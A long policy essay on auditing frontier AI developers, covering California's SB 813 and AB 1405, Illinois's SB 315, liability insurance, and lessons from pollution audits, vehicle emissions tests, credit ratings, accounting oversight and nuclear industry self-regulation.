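Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The law gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what a firm must submit to become an IVO, what criteria it must meet, and how it can lose its designation. Nine days after the signing, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027.

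An applicant must show its competence and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes. The agency then considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions that the assessed company does not control. Grounds for suspending or removing an IVO include misrepresentations in its audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

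An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a pass. The developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, however, and an IVO that earns $1 million a year from one client could lose that income after an unfavorable assessment. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

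The act also does not tell the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the first step of a regulatory market. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But each IVO proposes its own way of measuring risk, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both keep their designations.

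Every IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about any developer. The act also gives an IVO no right to see a developer's models or records, so the contract between them determines both access and publication of findings.

The act states that nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or operate an AI system in California. Developers who do hire one get a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has examined it under a standard identified by the agency is relevant, although it does not settle the case. But an audit could hurt the developer, since the injured person's lawyers would want to read the report and might find a warning that the company ignored.

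### What the legislature removed

Earlier drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version.

| Version | Public body in charge | What the private assessors would do | Legal benefit for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The attorney general | Certify models and withdraw certificates | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
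| January 2026 | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Certify models and withdraw certificates | None |
| June 2026 | The same commission, which would also publish standards | Judge whether systems substantially exceed the legal minimum | None at first; a July amendment made audits relevant in court |
| As signed | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks by methods they propose themselves | An audit is relevant in court but not conclusive |

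The presumption of reasonable care applied to lawsuits over injury or property damage, and strong enough evidence could rebut it. If a certified agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would have to argue that the developer had been careless even though a state-approved body had certified the model. The hospital might not have access to the tests behind the certificate.

This protection would have encouraged developers to join, but it would also have made a lenient certificate more valuable. Weil argues that developers who can be sued have a reason to reduce risk by any cost-effective means, while a legal shield mainly gives them a reason to do what earns it. His essay appeared before the signing and treats SB 813 as having failed, so this criticism applies to the 2025 draft, not the act.

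The presumption had been removed from the bill by January 2026. Opponents that month ranged from the California Chamber of Commerce to the Consumer Attorneys of California, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", which was fair because the scheme was voluntary and no longer offered companies much in return. Connecticut has chosen a middle course. Weil describes a pilot there in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

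The commission stayed in the bill longer. The June draft gave it seven members, including two from businesses that develop or deploy AI, an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general or a deputy. It would have published a minimum standard for meeting state law and an advanced one for IVOs to apply. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. The committee's staff suggested that working groups could draft the standards and recommend them to the commission. The final act kept the working groups but dropped the commission and both standards.

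The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31 to 7 and accepted the final version 37 to 0. The bill had become easier to support, though the Hugging Face attack in July probably changed some minds too.

### AB 1405 and the shortage of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the law creates a state registry of AI auditors who check whether systems comply with California law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An IVO is an auditor that the state has also recognised as expert in assessing risk. An ordinary auditor might confirm that a company follows the procedures a law requires, while an IVO might judge whether the company's model could help with a cyberattack.

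These independence standards matter because consulting and auditing easily overlap in a small field. A firm that audited safety procedures it had helped a developer write would be judging its own advice. Under the executive order, the agency must complete the first stage of the AB 1405 work by 1 December 2027. Newsom said this moved up the oversight of auditors by a year, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*.

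A registry lists the auditors companies can hire but does not require them to hire one. California's legislators had tried several times to require audits. One draft of SB 53 required large developers to pay for an annual audit and have the results sent to the attorney general, but the final law left this out. Bills on companion chatbots and healthcare AI also lost their audit requirements. In July 2026 the Assembly committee found that California had not yet enacted any such requirement.

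The committee suggested a reason, based on a letter from four business groups opposing AB 1405. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had neither full standards nor the resources for complex audits. This may have been true, but it also helped the case of companies that didn't want to be audited. Firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone has to hire them, and legislators are reluctant to require audits that few firms can perform. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

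OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Since neither act compels a developer to do anything, these endorsements are weak evidence of how the companies would react to an audit they could not refuse. Both companies also supported Illinois's mandatory audits, which is better evidence.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. It largely copies California's SB 53, including the safety framework and the $500 million revenue threshold. From 2028, developers above that threshold must also hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit.

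The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. It must list the auditors' conflicts of interest and describe the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. The developer must publish a high-level summary.

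| Question | SB 813 in California | SB 315 in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to take part? | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, among IVOs the state has designated | The developer |
| What does the auditor examine? | The risks of an AI system or model | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
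| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the contract allows | All material reasonably necessary |
| Who sees the findings? | Whoever the contract allows | Two state authorities; the public gets a summary |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | The auditor reports it and recommends changes; the state decides whether to act |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have experts attack its filters for 100 hours before each release, but its logs show only 60 hours for one model. Under SB 53, outsiders might never learn of the shortfall unless an employee reported it. In Illinois, an auditor who found it would have to consider whether it was a material deviation and, if so, record it with the company's explanation. The auditor cannot punish the developer, but the attorney general would have the kind of evidence that Bonta says he struggled to get from OpenAI.

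If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, 60 hours would probably comply. Stelling and colleagues found similarly vague wording in most frameworks, which leaves auditors without a precise standard to check against. A developer might also release several models between annual audits, and by the time an auditor examined those decisions, nobody could reverse them.

A bill in Massachusetts would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backs it, while OpenAI backs a narrower version. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

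TechNet warns that developers could face incompatible definitions of good practice as more states write their own rules. In an article excerpted in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *In The News*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, sees an advantage in states copying one another, because it could create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal". Illinois started from California's text, so a developer can prepare much of the same material for both states.

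### California's plan to make checks compulsory

In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended replacing California's voluntary scheme with a mandatory one. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn these into tests and run the tests throughout a model's training, development and use. The IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

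This plan would restore the government-set standards of Hadfield and Clark's proposal and add the compulsion that SB 813 lacked. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised the agency, and she is a senior adviser to Fathom, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*. She has worked on the idea for years, so her influence on the plan is unsurprising, but it means the state took advice on IVOs from an adviser to their main promoter.

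The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January.

### Separating facts from politics

Freedman argues that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. An IVO would find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and elected officials would decide how to respond. If the same agency did both, a governor who wanted to protect a local company could pressure the testers, or one hostile to the company could order a harsher test.

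Scholl answers that this insulation is fanciful. He says the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics, and Freedman offers no way to prevent the same thing from happening to AI tests. The vaccine example shows that good evidence may fail to settle a political dispute, but not that politics corrupted the evidence. People who want to know whether a vaccine is safe are still better off because somebody ran a proper trial.

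A bigger difficulty is that the technical work involves value judgments. To call a filter adequate, an IVO has to decide how skilled and patient an attacker the public should worry about, and how much to spend looking for a weakness. In Freedman's design, the government makes at least some of these choices when it sets the standards. SB 813 as signed leaves most of them to the IVO and its client. The separation would work better if IVOs reported their measurements and assumptions, and a public body decided whether the results were good enough.

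### Competing for the developer's business

Scholl's main objection is that if developers choose their IVO, an IVO's best strategy is to meet the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. He and Weil compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on payments from the banks whose securities they rated.

An IVO's reputation and the possible loss of its licence are supposed to prevent this, but Scholl doubts that either is strong enough. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The market for AI auditors could be even more concentrated. If California had three competent IVOs, officials might hesitate to remove one simply because that would leave developers with two.

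Customers may not demand strict checks either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose it in a fire. A company that buys access to an AI model may care more about what the model can do for its business, especially if a cyberattack or a biological weapon would harm somebody else.

Shopping around can weaken a certificate even if no IVO becomes more lenient. The strict assessor in the earlier example passes only 20% of inadequate safeguards, so its pass justifies 95% confidence. But a developer might be able to try three such IVOs in turn, keep any failures private, and publish the first pass. If the IVOs make their mistakes independently, an inadequate safeguard then has a 1 − 0.8³ chance of passing at least once, or about 49%, and a published pass justifies only 89% confidence.

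The EU makes it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. SB 813 has no such rule, but the agency could write one into its criteria for IVOs. California's November recommendations suggest considering a stronger remedy, in which officials would assign auditors to developers. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would also address the problem of developers paying their own auditors.

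Scholl warns that assigning IVOs at random would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true if every IVO gets an equal share of the work regardless of quality. The state could instead give more work to IVOs that find serious flaws others have missed, so that they compete to impress the state rather than the developer. Officials would have to recognise good work, and some IVOs might exaggerate small problems to look thorough. Nobody has shown that competition among AI auditors improves their methods, so the loss from random assignment might be small.

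### Insurance instead of certification

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that private experts may judge AI risk better than an agency, but wants them to lose money when they are wrong. He would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay. Each insurer would assess the developer, set the premium and policy conditions, and monitor the developer while the policy was in force. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but would have its own capital at stake.

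Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Today, manufacturers pay for the tests. He thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would hurt, which is often untrue of an AI model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive would work. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover, and there is a 2% chance each year that its agents cause $1 billion of damage. The insurer would pay out an average of $20 million a year and would have to charge at least that much. If better containment halved the chance, the expected payout would fall by $10 million a year. The insurer could then lower the premium, and the developer would have a reason to spend up to $10 million a year on containment.

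If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm from it is $100 million a year. The policy pays out at most $10 billion, so the insurer's expected cost is $1 million a year, and the premium would reflect about 1% of the expected harm.

Even that 1% would be hard to price. An insurer that thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would offer cheaper cover and take customers from a rival that had estimated the risk correctly. It would have a better than 99% chance of going 30 years without a claim. Competition corrects errors about common losses because they soon cost an insurer money, but it rewards underpricing when the loss is rare.

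Weil points out that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data, and that they can charge more when they are uncertain. This is a good answer for moderate losses, which eventually produce claims that improve the estimates. He concedes that it does not work for the largest losses. An insurer facing those would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, he writes, and no private capital could cover a disaster like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

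He suggests several additions for those cases. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as US nuclear operators do, which would give each an interest in how careful the others are. The government could cover losses above a certain amount. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that nearly happened, but judges would have to estimate the same small probabilities that insurers find difficult to estimate.

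Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce the risk of extreme ones. This is convincing for containment, since a developer that stops its agents from breaking into other companies also makes a worse loss of control less likely. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks a would-be terrorist may never prevent an ordinary insurance claim, so an insurer would have little financial reason to insist on it. An insurer also pays only if its client is liable, and it would be hard to prove in court which model had helped an attacker.

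Mandatory insurance therefore looks more promising for risks such as hacked companies and wiped databases than for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks were written to prevent. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover. That oversight would require officials with considerable technical knowledge, and the shortage of such officials is the main reason for using private verifiers.

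## Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution audits, vehicle tests and credit ratings

Under California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315, developers choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers can't easily test whether this makes AI auditors lenient, but they have tested for the same effect in industries where someone can repeat the auditor's measurements. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

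### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. All but the most polluting of these plants chose and paid a private firm to do the audit.

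The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to give up a client after three consecutive years. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the measurements and visits at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the readings.

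Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample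 of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' repeat readings found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention, for 73% of plants. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The table covers all the pollutants.

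| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, pooled pay, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed (*f*) | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was correct | 66% | 92% |

False passes fell from 29% of all readings to about 5%, a drop of roughly 80%. The last two rows follow from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as excessive. If they sometimes did, *f* would be higher in both groups. On this estimate, auditors under the old rules were about as lenient as the lenient assessor in the invented example at the start, who passed 70% of inadequate safeguards, while auditors under the new rules were stricter than that example's strict assessor, who passed 20%.

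In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the researchers found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that the new rules changed how firms reported and did not simply attract more honest ones.

### What made the plants cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

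The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits probably mattered most to these plants because the regulator was much more likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer might change little if no authority acts on the findings.

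Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the bonus began for all of them at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. The comparison within firms suggests that extra income alone did not make auditors honest, since a firm with more money could have measured properly for all its clients.

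The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. Without assignment, plants would keep looking for lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A government that pooled fees but let developers choose their auditors would therefore have little reason to expect a similar drop in false reports.

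As with the Clean Air Act study, the comparison with AI is loose. A second team could attack an AI model's filters a week after the first, but two honest, competent teams might get different results, so it would be unfair to dock the first team's pay over a difference. An AI auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex audits like these, the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time.

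### Vehicle tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. Most also sold repairs, which are worth far more than the test. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so garages had a reason to be lenient even without a bribe.

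*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After accounting for a car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, it found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each competitor turned roughly one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first competitor had perhaps three times that effect. The paper estimates that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

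The density of garages alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more of them when other garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the testing rules made it easier for mechanics to hide a fault by clearing the onboard computer. New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within a year or two, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

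Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. Still, they found leniency even though the state supervised garages fairly actively. In 2010, it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one for every garage, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. An AI auditor that also sells a developer advice or other testing would be in much the same position as a garage that sells repairs, and California would have to supervise it with far less experience of recognising false passes.

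### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and a higher rating lowers its interest costs. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve the quality of ratings.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, though the increase varied by industry. Where Fitch had a larger share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely correlated with bonds' market values.

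The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered relatively safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Companies rarely dropped the older agencies for Fitch. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. One possible explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring large profits for many years. If a competitor reduces those future profits, the agency gains less from being honest but still gains as much from pleasing a paying client. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so a lenient agency may face no consequences for a long time.

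A company could also gain from a third agency's rating without dropping either of the other two. Until July 2005, an important bond index classified each bond by the lower of its two main ratings. It then switched to the middle of three. If the two older agencies rated a bond just either side of the line between safe and risky, a favourable rating from Fitch could now move it to the safe side.

Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern without any leniency. But Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. They also got similar results when they used only Fitch's 1995 market share to predict its later growth. These checks make competition a plausible cause, though the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

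Banks could switch rating agencies more directly when seeking ratings for the bundled home loans behind the 2008 financial crisis. According to Scholl, if an agency's employee doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the client can still take its next bundle elsewhere. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result also leaves clients free to switch.

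Assessors that compete for clients' approval have a reason to be lenient, and both studies suggest that licensing and reputation do not fully prevent leniency. A monopoly would not necessarily be a good assessor either, since it could be slow, expensive or careless.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) blame these fees for the auditor's failure to act on signs of fraud. The damage to Andersen's reputation then drove away its other clients, but only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions.

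Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of their audits, and can fine a firm or bar it. It inspects every year the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

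The board gets most of its money from a compulsory annual fee on public companies, based largely on their market value. The SEC approves the board's budget. A company that dislikes an inspection therefore cannot stop paying, and an audit firm cannot cut off the board's main source of income.

Under the act, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers. Auditors also may not sell certain other services to their audit clients. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

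Research suggests that the inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments refused. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These are indirect measures of quality, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive than Gujarat's repeat readings.

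Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It could read an auditor's files and ask why the auditor had ignored a failed test. But an inspector of AI audits would often have to decide what a competent audit should have included, whereas financial auditors had detailed accounting rules long before 2002. Like the FAA, the body would also need to be able to repeat the decisive tests.

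### Four ways to pay for AI audits

An oversight board makes the auditee-pays arrangement safer without replacing it. Other proposals change who pays, who chooses, or both.

| Model | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy: developers pay into a fund, which hires the assessors | No single developer can reward or dismiss its assessor | Developers may influence the fund together, or leave it if the levy is voluntary |
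| Assignment: a public body picks the assessor, whoever pays | Developers cannot shop for a lenient verdict | The public body must recognise good work and resist political pressure |
| Public funding: taxpayers pay the assessors | Assessors do not need the developer's money | Budgets can fall, and a government may want to protect its own AI companies |
| Philanthropy: donors pay the assessors | Assessors can refuse the developer's money | Donations are unpredictable, and the developer still controls access |

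Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed levy. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the requirements for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would help start the fund.

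A company with $20 billion in capital spending would pay $10 million. That should cover an audit at the third of Brundage's four assurance levels, which costs several million dollars a year, and leave money for a second team to repeat some of the tests. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, while the cloud company that owns the data centres has a great deal. A levy on total spending on AI development would match the risk more closely.

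Starting the fund through the companies' own association would be quick, but the companies could set its terms before anyone else had a say. They could also threaten to leave if an assessor caused too much trouble. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would remove that threat, but it would need a law.

A company can pay an auditor that someone else assigns. When the European Commission assigns a notified body, for example, the provider still pays it. Assignment prevents the company from choosing an assessor likely to pass it, provided the assessor cannot hope to earn more from other work for that company. In Gujarat, the researchers controlled both assignment and payment, so their results do not show how well assignment works when the company still pays.

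Public funding would let assessors work on risks that no developer wants to pay to investigate. It would also make taxpayers cover one of the developers' business costs, unless the government recovered the money through a fee. Public funding alone does not give an assessor the right to see a model or the records behind it.

Philanthropy has funded much of the field so far, and the evaluator METR refuses payment from the companies whose models it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too small and unpredictable to support regular assessments of the whole industry. Donors can also have their own interests, such as investments in AI companies or strong views about the technology.

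Under all four models, an assessor may have personal reasons to be lenient. Many people with the necessary skills have worked for an AI company and may still own its shares, and others may hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. In a field this small, a long wait would exclude some of the best assessors, while a short one might do little to discourage someone who hopes to be hired.

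## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry bodies with and without a regulator behind them

Companies can also check one another through a body they all fund. American nuclear operators have done this since 1979, and chemical companies tried a much weaker version ten years later. Frontier AI developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not inspect its members.

### Inspectors from other power plants

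In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year because they realised that one operator's mistakes would affect them all, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

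About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant. Some are INPO staff and others work for rival operators, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watches crews handle exercises in a control-room simulator and examines maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and management. It judges the plant by INPO's own objectives, which often go beyond the law. The next team checks whether the plant has fixed the problems the last one found.

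At the end of the visit, the team privately gives the operator's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The team also shares hunches that it would not put in the written report. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's board, and as a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never suspended a member as of 2007, but a suspended operator would have trouble getting insurance. Members of the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have told INPO to let the insurer read their inspection reports.

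Formally, INPO is not very independent. Its directors are executives of the companies it inspects, and those companies pay nearly all its costs, which were $81.6 million in 2007. However, it does not lobby for nuclear power.

INPO also has a written agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. INPO tells the NRC about general problems and keeps its findings about each plant private, though it encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires the operator to report, it must make sure the NRC is told. Boeing's representatives had no such duty when they learned how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS.

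### Asleep at Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, and called the problems "longstanding", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. The next year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, and the agency charged no violation.

In March 1987, the NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The NRC (1988) stated the following February that the practice was widespread and had gone on for some time, and that managers knew about it. The agency ordered the plant to shut down, and almost a year later it was still discussing when the plant could restart.

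The plant's owner had therefore tolerated a damning private report for more than two years, but it could not ignore a closure, because a closed plant earns no revenue. The case does not reflect especially well on the NRC either, since its own inspector had seen part of the problem in 1985.

Joseph Rees wrote the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to how operators depend on one another's conduct. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but he also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Even if INPO rarely shares its assessments, the possibility can worry a chief executive who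 is thinking of ignoring a bad rating.

### A better record with several possible causes

In the early 1980s, the typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its safety systems shut the reactor down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. INPO had not given any plant a 5 for more than a decade.

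How much of this INPO caused is hard to say, because all the operators joined, leaving no American non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a working paper on the chemical industry that a programme's effect is hard to isolate when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time. Other factors could also have contributed, since the NRC was regulating the plants throughout, operators replaced some troublesome equipment, and they had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

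The figures also come from INPO itself, and some of them measure commercial performance as much as safety. A plant can run at full power for months with a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed. In 2002, the industry learned that corrosion had badly damaged the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, even though INPO regularly inspected the plant and the NRC oversaw it. INPO partly blamed the plant's safety culture, and in 2005 it added a set of safety-culture principles to its inspection criteria.

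### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

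Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. One, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody from outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

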